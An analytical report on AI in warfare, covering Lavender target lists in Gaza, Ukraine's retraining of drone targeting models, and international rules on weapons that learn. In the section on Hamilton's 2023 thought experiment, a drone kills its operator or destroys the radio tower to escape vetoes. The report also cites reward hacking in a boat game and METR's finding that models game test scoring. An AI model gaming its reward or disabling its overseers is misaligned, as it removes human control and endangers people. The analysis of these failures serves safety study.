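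One of them, B., defended the practice, saying that he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. A program applies the same standard to everyone, which is an advantage over an angry analyst. That advantage shrinks if angry or hurried people set the threshold, and B. himself described being shouted at to produce more targets.

Like the American bomb crew over Kosovo, an analyst needs information that the software did not supply. Rereading a database entry will not reveal that it links a phone to the wrong man, but drone images or a recent report from an informant might. Automation bias makes a hurried analyst less likely to look for such evidence.

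The military could settle much of this by publishing how often analysts rejected a name. If about 10% of the names were wrong, careful reviewers should have removed about 3,700 of 37,000. A rejection rate close to zero would support the officers' account. Records of the time spent on each name and of every change to the threshold would also help. Human Rights Watch sent the military detailed questions in May 2024 and had received no answers when it published *Gaza* that September. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, points to signs that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but says nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

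*Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris, reports that some critics have called Lavender a "Crimes Against Humanity Machine". That name assigns too much responsibility to the software. Suppose the military strikes ten homes, each containing one listed man and ten civilians, and nine of the ten listed men are fighters. If everyone inside dies, the strikes kill 9 fighters and 101 civilians. A perfect list would have spared 11 of those civilians, the man listed by mistake and the ten people with him. The other 90 would still have died, because commanders had decided to bomb fighters in their homes.

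## Ukraine's retraining of drone targeting on battlefield footage

Engineers in Ukraine change the targeting models themselves, whereas officers in Gaza could lengthen a target list without changing the model behind it. Drones film the front, people label the footage, and developers use it to update their target recognition models. Soldiers then fly drones with the new versions, and those drones film more footage. This is retraining rather than learning in use, because people test and release each version. Whether it makes the drones more lethal depends on what "lethal" means and how carefully people check the data.

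### From a drone's camera to a new model

In 2022, volunteers who later became the Avengers team at Ukraine's defence ministry began labelling Russian vehicles in footage from roadside cameras on main roads and training models to recognise them. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, these models became less useful when Russian forces left northern Ukraine and their vehicles stopped moving freely along the roads. The team switched to drone footage, in which vehicles appear at different angles and sizes.

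Most of the footage now comes from DELTA, the military's battle management system, which shows enemy positions on a digital map. Detection software processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. In Military Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield AI data to allies in world-first move* (2026), Yuriy Myronenko, a deputy defence minister, says that the people fighting supply the data themselves. Units also have a material reason to film, because they earn points for strikes they can confirm on video, with more points for a tank than for a soldier, and exchange them for drones and other equipment.

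Labellers then mark the vehicles and people in the footage and assign each to a category. The ministry didn't have enough staff for this, so volunteers and private companies helped. The Avengers team wrote common rules for them, covering details such as resolution and season.

The ministry puts the archive at 5 million labelled frames. UNIAN's *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ*, which relays a New York Times report, describes 5 million videos. At 30 frames per second, 5 million consecutive frames would make only about 46 hours of video. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the number of flights is a better guide to how varied the archive is. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, put that number in the tens of thousands, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*.

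Ukraine retrained publicly available models on footage from the front, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. A drone maker can request footage that matches its drone's camera and flying height, and train only on that. The Avengers team found that several small models, each for one kind of footage, were much more accurate than one large model. Small models also fit on cheap onboard computers. Companies train the models in a sandbox, an isolated computer system, without direct access to the videos.

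Before a model leaves the sandbox, developers count its false positives and missed targets. The Avengers team compares models on a separate validation set that contains no training images, because a model can score well on pictures it has already seen. In CSIS's example, the set for one type of tank might include pictures of it in other colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind an anti-drone net, which test whether the model misses disguised tanks. To test for false positives, the set also needs pictures of objects that are not targets, such as tractors and ambulances, but CSIS mentions none.

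The finished model goes onto the drone's computer, where a category from the archive, such as tanks, becomes an option on the weapon's menu. Ukrainian developers encrypt this software, but the Russian developers of the Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia had not encrypted theirs.

Zvook is a network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound. Its developers need about a week to collect enough recordings of a new weapon, and then they update every station remotely. A drone in a dugout without a network connection, by contrast, would need someone to install new software by hand, so neighbouring units could be flying drones with different versions.

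### Access for companies and allies

In January 2026 Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster, and the American company Palantir launched a data platform called Dataroom. It was first meant to help developers build software that detects and intercepts enemy drones, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Brave1 спільно з Palantir запускають платформу Dataroom*. More than 100 Ukrainian companies have access to the platform, and its recordings cover different weather, times of day and sensors, according to *Smart weapons* by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. Intercepting drones endangers fewer civilians than attacking vehicles, although falling wreckage can kill people and an interceptor could mistake a friendly drone for an enemy one.

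The ministry's own platform, Avengers Labs, also covers ground targets. The government approved access for allies in March 2026, and Britain signed an agreement in August. Ukraine charges nothing for the data, but companies must license the software they develop to the Ukrainian military. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that up to a dozen British firms will work with anonymised footage, which they cannot download and which Ukraine releases after a delay. The delay protects Ukrainian troops but makes the footage less current.

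A defence source told the military publisher Janes that Britain was considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for "decision support and target identification functions" (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*). A British model trained on this footage would need new tests before the army used it elsewhere, because the vehicles and terrain would differ from those in the footage (distribution shift).

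On 18 August 2026 the ministry announced that Ukrainian units were using more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision to strike targets, according to Ракурс's *70 систем с искусственным интеллектом используют ВСУ*. The ministry's description includes software that navigates without GPS, recognises objects or keeps a drone on course to its target, so the figure is not a count of autonomous weapons. It also doesn't show how many drones carry such software. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it produced that year. The ministry now wants AI on every drone at the front.

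The variety of systems gives little protection against a mistake in a shared archive. If labellers have marked a type of farm trailer as a rocket launcher, models from several companies may learn the same error. This would cause a common-mode failure across drones with different designs and software.

### Why developers need so much footage

A model's error often falls roughly as a power of the number of training examples, N. Suppose, for illustration, that the error is proportional to N to the power of −0.3. Halving it then requires multiplying N by 2 to the power of 1/0.3, or about 10. A model with a 20% error after training on 50,000 frames would reach 10% at 500,000 frames, 5% at 5 million and 2.5% at 50 million. The first halving would take 450,000 more frames, and the third would take 45 million more.

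This calculation assumes that new frames add new information. A thousand pictures of one tank in an open field may help less than a hundred pictures of different tanks in woods or at night. LB.ua's *Штучний інтелект допомагає бійцям ЗСУ виявляти 12 тисяч ворожих цілей щотижня* (2024) reports that in September 2024 the ministry mentioned tanks hidden in woodland and infantry fighting vehicles on dirt roads as cases its model was learning to recognise better.

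Old footage also loses value, as the roadside recordings did, because crews add nets and new camouflage, the enemy brings in other vehicles, and the landscape changes with the season. Suppose an army collects 200,000 useful frames a month, while its existing stock loses 10% of its value each month. The stock stops growing at 2 million frames, when the monthly loss equals the 200,000 frames gained. From then on, the army must keep collecting at that rate just to hold the error steady. By the formula above, halving the error would take a stock of about 20 million frames, and so about 2 million new frames every month.

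"Self-improving" is a misleading description of this process. According to CSIS, recognition models need continuous updates to stay accurate against new decoys and camouflage. A model's twentieth version may recognise no more enemy tanks than its first did, because the enemy has also adapted.

The ministry's published figures don't show whether its models have improved. In 2024 it reported 12,000 automatic detections a week, and in 2026 it reported that its software found 70% of enemy targets in the video. The first figure would rise with the number of video streams even if the model stayed the same, so it can't be compared with the second.

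### How retraining can make a model worse

Strike footage shows only what a unit chose to attack. Suppose a unit films 1,000 vehicles and attacks the 100 with the highest targeting scores. The footage may show that 90 of these were military, but it doesn't show how many of the other 900 were military. Developers therefore learn about false positives among high scores but not about missed targets. The points system could narrow the data further, because units have more reason to submit a clear hit on a tank than a strike on a tractor.

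The ministry's video system also gives priority to streams that show fighting or large movements of troops and vehicles, and puts flights over nearly empty fields last. This is a sensible use of analysts' time. But if developers build their training data mainly from the events that analysts record, the data will include few images of ordinary fields with farm machinery, which the model needs in order to learn what not to attack.

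Later training can also reinforce an earlier mistake. The Avengers team set out to build models that help analysts with labelling, so a person may only have to check a suggested label rather than choose one. Suppose new footage shows 100 farm trailers, and the current model suggests "rocket launcher" for 30 of them. Tired labellers correct 10 and accept 20, and the next model trains on those 20 false examples. If the same people labelled the test pictures in the same way, they will have marked some trailers there as rocket launchers too, and the new model will score higher when it repeats the mistake. Developers can prevent this by having people label the test pictures without seeing the model's suggestions.

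Decoys can enter the data in a similar way. Both armies use inflatable tanks and dummy artillery, and CSIS says recognition software detects decoys that fool the human eye. The software can learn this only if labellers recognised the decoys in the training footage. If a drone hits an inflatable tank and the unit reports destroying a real one, the video trains the next model to attack inflatable tanks. The effect resembles data poisoning, except that the enemy needs no access to the archive and may only have wanted the other side to waste a drone. Thermal footage from before the strike could expose many decoys, because it can show whether a vehicle's engine was recently running, but an enemy could put a heater inside the decoy.

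A new version can also lose abilities that the old one had, a problem engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Training on new pictures changes the same internal values that the model uses to recognise old ones, so a model updated only on winter footage may get worse at recognising vehicles in summer. Engineers can reduce the problem by mixing older pictures into the new training data, but they then have to decide how much outdated material to keep.

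Small, separate models let engineers retrain the model for night footage without changing the one for daylight, but they also require more testing. If each of 70 systems received one new version a month, someone would have to test 840 versions a year. Units can return to an older version if someone notices that the new one is worse.

### Four meanings of "more lethal"

A more lethal drone force could mean more hits per drone, more drones flown per operator, more categories of target attacked or more wrongful deaths. The evidence from Ukraine is strongest for hits per drone. CSIS estimates that AI guidance raises the success rate of attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. The table also gives the rates that operators reported in interviews and the average number of drones needed for one hit (1 divided by the success rate).

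| Type of attack | Success rate | Drones per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Most missions with small, cheap drones, according to operators | 10–15% | 7–10 |
| Highly skilled operators | 30–50% | 2–3 |
| Without AI guidance, CSIS estimate | 10–20% | 5–10 |
| With AI guidance, CSIS estimate | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 |

CSIS drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Interviews are weaker evidence than a trial in which similar crews fly both kinds of drone against similar targets. Manufacturers have a commercial interest in reporting a high hit rate, and crews may save guided drones for their best opportunities. A hit means only that the drone struck within what operators call a reasonable radius, so it may damage a tank without destroying it.

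The size of the gain also depends on how often the pilot hits without guidance. CSIS's summary that guidance makes success three to four times as likely fits a starting rate of 20%. For a skilled pilot who already hits half the time, guidance would make success only 1.4 to 1.6 times as likely.

Retraining may explain little of this gain. CSIS attributes it to autonomous navigation, especially on the final approach. Software can home in on a target the pilot has chosen, as the usual Molniya does, without being retrained. Breaking Defense mentions the retrained models and the higher hit rate in the same sentence, which can make retraining look like the cause.

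The distance at which drones recognise targets is stronger evidence that the models have improved. It rose from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, though better cameras may have contributed. Portable Russian jammers protect a radius of only about 200 to 300 metres, so a drone can now lock on well before it reaches the jamming.

There is much less evidence that one person can control more drones. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and small drones and no infantry, but people steered the machines remotely. CSIS found swarms, in which drones coordinate with one another, only in small experiments.

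Software that guides a drone on its final approach saves the pilot little time. If a flight takes 15 minutes and the software handles the last minute, the pilot can fly about 4.3 missions an hour instead of 4. The pilot's hits per hour would still rise from 0.6 to 3.2 if the success rate went from 15% to 75%. A drone that searches an area by itself would save much more time, and Ukraine's Ministry of Defence lists autonomous search among the common uses of models trained on its data. The number of operators can also grow, because soldiers learn to use the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

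Target categories have multiplied since the roadside cameras, and the archive now includes infantry, artillery, air defence systems and drones. The recognition software of the Ukrainian company ZIR, trained on open-source data, can also identify civilian cars and minivans, though not necessarily to attack them. A model with no category for cars might classify them as military vehicles, and a crew can use the category to exclude them. But soldiers also travel in civilian cars, so a crew could also use the category to select cars as targets. An investigator would need the rules on what the drone may attack, as well as the list of categories, to know how a category is used.

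### Wrongful deaths and the claim that accuracy spares civilians

Better guidance can protect civilians, because a drone that misses its target may explode somewhere else. An army loses between five and six drones for every hit at a success rate of 15%, but only one for every three hits at 75%. Many of the lost drones fall in empty fields, but some come down near people. Pilots may also have to steer by poor video that is two to three seconds late, so recognition software on the drone could detect a bus before they see it.

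None of this helps when a drone accurately hits the wrong target. A model recognises objects by their appearance, but the lawfulness of an attack often depends on facts a camera can't show. A van may carry soldiers or a family. Ukraine and Russia both use Soviet-designed tanks, so recognising a tank's type doesn't establish whose it is.

UNIAN describes software that can detect a tiny human figure in a winter forest where a human observer might miss it. Detecting a person is much easier than establishing that he is a soldier who isn't wounded or trying to surrender. Better detection could put civilians at greater risk if it finds people who would otherwise have stayed hidden and nobody checks who they are.

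Wrongful attacks can increase even as the error rate falls. If an army makes 1,000 attacks and 4% hit the wrong target, it makes 40 wrongful attacks. If retraining halves the error rate to 2% but cheap guidance raises the number of attacks to 4,000, it makes 80. Better recognition therefore spares civilians only if the army is trying to avoid them and the number of attacks doesn't grow by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks.

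A person who checks the target can sometimes supply information that the camera doesn't capture. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence states that a human operator makes the final decision on selecting and attacking a target. But the ministry's page about Avengers Labs describes search missions in which the drone detects a target by itself and then acts "in accordance with the mission logic", which could include attacking without an operator's approval.

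According to UNIAN, most drones with AI still need a pilot to confirm the target, but both sides have used small numbers of fully autonomous attack drones. Fedorov, who has since left the ministry, set up an investment fund that aims to bring fully autonomous weapons to the battlefield in 2027.

The Ukrainian figures don't measure how often drones attack the wrong target. The ministry's 70% detection rate means that the software misses about 30% of known targets, but the rate doesn't account for false positives, so software that marked every vehicle as a target would score 100%. The true share of missed targets may also be higher than 30%, since a target that neither people nor software noticed isn't counted.

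An executive at one company that had used the platform claimed a false alarm rate below 5% during training. UNIAN's account doesn't make clear whether this is the share of alerts that were wrong or the share of harmless objects that caused an alert. Suppose a drone films 1,000 objects, including 10 real targets, and finds 7 of those targets. It would produce less than one false alert on average if 5% of alerts were wrong, and about 50 if 5% of harmless objects caused an alert. The rate could also be much worse in combat than in training.

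United Nations monitors count civilian casualties in Ukraine by type of weapon, including short-range drones, but these counts don't show whether a pilot or software chose the target. In the clearest case so far, investigators attribute three deaths in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 to a Russian drone that chose its own target.

Ukraine could measure its errors unusually well because it films so many strikes. The ministry reports that DELTA records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit every day. If independent reviewers checked a random sample of 1,000 strikes and found that 1% had hit the wrong target, the margin of error would be about 0.6 percentage points. The sample would have to include strikes that units never submitted for points. For many vehicles, the reviewers would also need evidence beyond the video to establish who was inside.

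## Weapons that learn in use: the 2023 drone story and the rules on machine learning

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described to a London conference a simulation in which a drone killed its operator. The story spread around the world within days, and Hamilton then explained that no such simulation had taken place. His story shows how a badly chosen goal can reward disobedience, a danger even in a weapon that stops learning before launch. If a weapon keeps learning in use, there is the added danger that such behaviour may appear only after testing.

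### The story and the correction

The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, published a summary of the talk. The drone's task was to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and an operator had the final say over each attack. Training had rewarded the drone for destroying the sites, so it lost points whenever the operator refused an attack. "It killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective," Hamilton said. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone instead destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

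On 2 June the society added a correction. Hamilton said he had misspoken and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, though he still considered the outcome plausible. An Air Force spokeswoman denied that the service had run such a simulation. The story is therefore an argument whose strength depends on its assumptions, rather than evidence of what a drone did.

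### How a score can reward disobedience

The drone in the story was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives points and adjusts itself to earn more. Suppose it earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys. It finds ten sites, and the operator vetoes four of the attacks. The drone earns 60 points if it obeys, but it can earn 100 by killing the operator and attacking all ten sites. Engineers call this a misspecified objective, because the score leaves out something the designers care about.

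A 50-point penalty for killing the operator reduces the reward for doing so to 50, less than the drone earns by obeying. But the drone can still earn 100 by destroying the tower. If the designers penalise that too, it can fly out of range of the operator's signal.

| Scoring rule | Obey every veto | Kill the operator | Destroy the tower | Fly out of radio contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points per site destroyed | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
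| The same, minus 50 for killing the operator | 60 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, minus 50 for killing the operator or destroying the tower | 60 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 10 points per site destroyed, but only if the operator approved the attack | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Awarding points only for approved attacks is a better solution than a growing list of penalties, because a drone that silences its operator then earns nothing. But if the drone could alter the pictures it sends, it might get all ten attacks approved and earn 100 points.

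Rewarding obedience directly can also go wrong. If the drone earned 10 points for every veto it accepted, obeying would be worth 60 + 40 = 100 points, the same as removing the veto. But it could then earn more by proposing targets the operator would probably refuse. For example, it would earn 300 points if it proposed 30 tractors and accepted a veto on each.

Hamilton's story also assumes that the drone is allowed to attack when it receives no message from the operator. A separate program could block every launch that lacks a signed approval. If the learning process can't change that program, destroying the tower would not help the drone attack, however it is scored.

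A drone trained by reinforcement learning also usually has to try a tactic, often many times, before it learns that the tactic earns more points. It could learn to attack its operator this way only if the simulation included the operator as something it could destroy. It could more plausibly learn to fly out of radio contact, because almost any realistic simulation would include hills and a limited radio range.

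Real programs do exploit badly chosen scores. In 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained on a boat-racing game. The program circled, hitting the same bonus targets, and never finished the race, but still scored about 20% more than human players on average. In 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported that advanced models sometimes game the scoring of their tests instead of doing the task.

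These findings support Hamilton's general point, but they don't show that a weapon would attack its operator. The models METR tests can write programs, run them and examine the computer they are working on. A target recognition model only assigns scores to images and cannot plan an attack on a radio tower. Exploiting a flaw in a computer test is also very different from attacking a person. The comparison would be closer if an army let a general-purpose model plan a drone's mission and control its weapons.

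### No known case in a fielded weapon

Hamilton's imaginary drone learned in a simulation, so it isn't necessarily an example of learning in use. An army could train such a drone, freeze its software and launch it with the bad behaviour already learned. Careful tests beforehand might reveal the problem.

Nobody appears to have publicly documented a fielded weapon that changes its own target recognition model after launch. Many weapons react to new information without changing in this way. A Harpy attacks whichever radar it finds, and a Patriot computer can reclassify an aircraft as its flight path changes, but both follow fixed rules. If engineers reset either system and replayed the same sensor data, it would reach the same answer.

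Secrecy makes it hard to rule out an undocumented case, but captured weapons could provide evidence. Investigators could look for a training program on the onboard computer. They could also compare the models from two drones that left the factory with the same software. Different internal values would suggest that at least one model had changed. The Ukrainian findings on the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia mention a list of target categories but no learning in flight.

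Such weapons may be rare for practical reasons. A loitering munition destroys itself in its only attack, so it can't learn from the result. It could send its sensor data to other drones, but that requires a radio link, which an enemy can jam.

A reusable drone could learn from its own attacks, but it would need reliable information about whether it had hit the right target. Suppose it starts with a threshold of 0.85 and lowers it by 0.01 whenever its camera records an explosion at the point of impact. Because its missiles cause explosions whether they hit tanks or tractors, ten attacks would lower the threshold to 0.75 even if every target had been a tractor.

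Armies might still want weapons that learn in use, because a drone that adapted to fresh snow or new camouflage during a mission might make fewer mistakes than one with a fixed model trained on summer photographs. Retraining between missions, as Ukraine does, is slower but offers much of the same benefit and lets people test the updated model.

### Why a test of one version says little about the next

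Suppose testers run 3,000 trials of a drone and see no wrong attacks. If its true rate of wrong attacks were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, provided the trials resemble the conditions of use.

That conclusion applies only to the version they tested. If 100 drones each fly 20 missions and change after every one, they produce 2,000 new versions. Giving each version the same test would take 6 million trials. If a drone changes during a flight, there is no time to test the new version before the drone uses it.

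Testers could instead examine the learning process by running thousands of simulated campaigns, letting the drone learn in each one, and counting how often the resulting version is dangerous. This is sensible, but it shows only how the drone responds to experiences like the simulated ones. An enemy could expose the drone to experiences the testers did not include, such as repeated decoys that teach it to ignore real tanks.

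A safer design would keep some limits outside the part that learns. If a separate program enforces the permitted area, a minimum threshold and a maximum number of attacks, testers can check those limits thoroughly. The drone might still attack a tractor inside the permitted area, but the limits would cap the damage.

If each drone learned separately, their models would gradually diverge, making a common-mode failure less likely. Faults would also be harder to repair, since one corrected version might not suit all the drones. After a wrongful attack, investigators would need the exact version of the model that was running at the time, which the drone may have overwritten or destroyed.

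### What Directive 3000.09 requires after a change

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It appears not to have revised the directive in 2026. A 2023 law requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or weapons that learn. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have said that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that a person does not have to control the weapon manually.

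The directive requires new tests after a weapon changes, including when machine learning changes its operating state. This works well for retraining, because engineers can test each new version before they install it, but it is much harder to apply to learning in use. If every change the weapon makes to itself counts, a drone that learned in flight would have to stop attacking until someone had tested the result. That reading comes close to an implicit ban on learning during a mission. The Pentagon could instead argue that it had tested the learning process in advance, along with the limits on what the weapon can learn. The requirement doesn't clearly settle which reading is right.

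Three senior officials must approve a weapon covered by the directive's special review before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need". Congress has since required notification of any waiver. The law also requires an annual report to Congress, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

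The directive also requires that people can disengage or deactivate deployed AI systems that behave in unintended ways. A drone with no radio link would have trouble meeting this requirement in flight unless it could detect the problem and stop itself. It might fail to detect the problem if it had learned to treat the wrong behaviour as normal.

### Two clauses in the December 2025 draft

States are discussing international rules on such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. The treaty's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) produced a draft on 18 December 2025 with two clauses on weapons that change. Both clauses set out what states "should" do, and the group had agreed on the wording only provisionally.

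The machine-learning clause, paragraph III.7.C, asked states to ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". It did not define "mission parameters", but the term probably refers to limits like those mentioned in the preceding paragraph, on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.

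On that reading, a drone that learned to attack ambulances as well as tanks would clearly break the rule. A drone that learned to classify tractors as tanks might not, because its permitted target type would still be "tanks". The clause would be stronger if it also covered changes to how the weapon recognises its targets.

The word "significantly" allows harmless adjustments, such as a small change of route, but does not specify who decides what is significant. A drone cannot pause mid-mission for legal review, so designers would have to translate the word into fixed limits beforehand.

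The draft's rule on real-time machine learning would also not have covered Hamilton's drone if it had learned in a simulation to ignore vetoes and then flown with a fixed model. The draft dealt with that danger elsewhere, by asking states to test weapons in realistic simulations and to ensure that the people responsible can anticipate and control the weapons' effects.

The modifications clause, paragraph IV.2, called for states to review any further development or modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets, or on its expected effects. The review was meant to check that the weapon still complied with the laws of war. Like the American requirement for new tests, this clause suits retraining better than learning in use.

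Small changes could escape review. Suppose an army installs a new model every month, and each one makes wrong attacks 5% more often than the one before. Each update may look insignificant on its own, but after twelve updates the rate would be 1.05¹² ≈ 1.8 times the original. Reviewers would catch this increase only if they compared each new model with the last one they had fully reviewed, as well as with the one just before it.

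The December draft had no clause on hacking or spoofing, although the guiding principles that the convention's members set out in 2019 call for states to consider "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing" when they develop or acquire new weapons in this field. The omission matters because the machine-learning clause concerns changes made by the weapon itself, and the modifications clause is ill-suited to changes an intruder makes in secret. The draft's general requirement that people control a weapon's effects might cover such attacks, but it gave designers no specific duty to prevent them.

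On 3 September 2026 Russia proposed adding other language from 2019 on the risks of unintended attacks, loss of control, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists. The passage it read out did not mention hacking.

### What survived in September 2026

The expert group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, proposed on the final evening to "stop the clock" so the talks could continue. The official adoption date is therefore 4 September, although the group finished in the early hours of 5 September.

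The group probably kept the machine-learning clause in some form. Hours before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that it understood paragraph 36(d) not to rule out autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", including self-protection and navigation. That statement would make little sense if the group had dropped the clause, but it doesn't show whether the paragraph still named real-time machine learning.

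Türkiye's reading is reasonable for navigation, since a drone that finds a better route around a storm hasn't chosen a new kind of target. It is harder to justify for self-protection, because a drone that learns to attack whatever it classifies as a threat could greatly widen its range of targets while its operators describe this as defence.

The fate of the modifications clause is less certain. Several states had supported it earlier in the week. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate on 2 September, records Ukraine calling the clause "an important safeguard against misuse of technologies". Ukraine rejected the view that the clause merely repeated the requirement to review new weapons, saying that the clause dealt with changes to existing ones. Peru and Mozambique also supported reviews of later changes.

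Britain wanted to replace the test of a "substantial" impact with a "material" one, which it said was more familiar in legal reviews. The change could matter because even a small adjustment to a model might be material if it causes the model to mistake ambulances for troop carriers. In den Bosch adopted "material" throughout his revised draft the next morning, explaining that "substantially" was unhelpfully ambiguous, according to the United Nations transcript of that meeting.

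According to the United Nations transcript, the United States said that afternoon that it could not accept the modifications clause, citing concerns it had explained at earlier meetings. Russia wanted to delete one of the clauses on reviews as redundant, but the transcript omits that clause's letter, so it is unclear which one Russia meant. Britain supported reviews but pointed out that the draft seemed to cover whether the modification itself was lawful, when a state needs to know whether the modified weapon can still be used lawfully.

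Brazil suggested returning to an earlier American proposal about substantial changes to the circumstances in which a weapon can be used lawfully. This might have satisfied the United States, but the proposal risks being circular, because a state may have to review the modified weapon to find out whether those circumstances have changed. The chair put the paragraph aside for further work.

US practice alone does not easily explain the American objection, since the Pentagon's own directive already requires new tests after changes. The objection may have more to do with agreeing to an international text. The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that requires legal reviews of new weapons, and it repeatedly asked the group not to write as if every state had the same legal duties.

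Türkiye, which is also outside the protocol, mentioned legal reviews in paragraph 37 on the final evening, so the text still included some requirement for reviews, though this doesn't show that the requirement covered modifications. The exact wording is in the adopted report, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

Human Rights Watch reports that the final text dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and to the design and development of weapons. It says Russia, the United States and some other states weakened the text by insisting on changes to widely supported provisions.

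The loss of these terms matters most for weapons that change in use. Britain said during the talks that traceability means being able to reconstruct the data and decision logic behind an AI system's output. Without such a record, investigators might never learn which version of a model had attacked a bus. The chair later told a preparatory meeting that the text still required people to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. That general principle is useful but harder to check than a requirement to keep records.

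### The mandate for 2028

The September text was not binding, and it left the convention's members to decide in November whether to negotiate a treaty. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states in favour of negotiations based on the group's text, including 70 of the convention's members, or about 55% of them. Those states had endorsed versions of the text written before the final cuts. Automated Decision Research monitors governments for Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, but others can check the public statements it used for the count.

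The United States and Russia preferred national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The United States also sought flexibility in the provisions on human judgement. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that, at the preparatory meeting in September, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new preventive restrictions. Russia argued that existing law applies, that autonomous weapons can reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control.

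Existing law already forbids attacks on civilians, whatever software a weapon uses. It doesn't specify how many trials a retrained model needs, or whether a drone may change its threshold in flight. States could answer these questions differently under national guidelines, and a country might learn an enemy's answers only in battle.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty with two additional rules. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers. A weapon might correctly recognise the bus but attack it after it had returned to civilian use and regained its protection.

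The proposed rule would make a learning weapon's task simpler, because a tank usually remains a military object throughout a mission. But the rule would not stop the weapon from learning to mistake a tractor for a tank, so the ICRC also wanted to keep the requirements for realistic testing and for adequately predictable and reliable targeting.

Stop Killer Robots likewise wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It told the expert group that measures to ensure human control must be "obligations, not options", and that a treaty should prohibit systems that cannot meet them. Its director later complained that states had diluted three years of work in the last hours of the September session.

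In November 2026 the convention's members failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, but they compromised by giving an expert group two years to develop an instrument, according to Anews. The group can also recommend whether the result should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. The month before, 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument in a UN General Assembly committee, and the Red Cross urged states to act on that call.

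The new group has until late 2028 to produce an instrument. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a majority cannot overrule an American or Russian objection to a clause on modifications or machine learning. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as governments did in 1997 when they banned anti-personnel mines. Neither the United States nor Russia joined that ban, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that accepted it.
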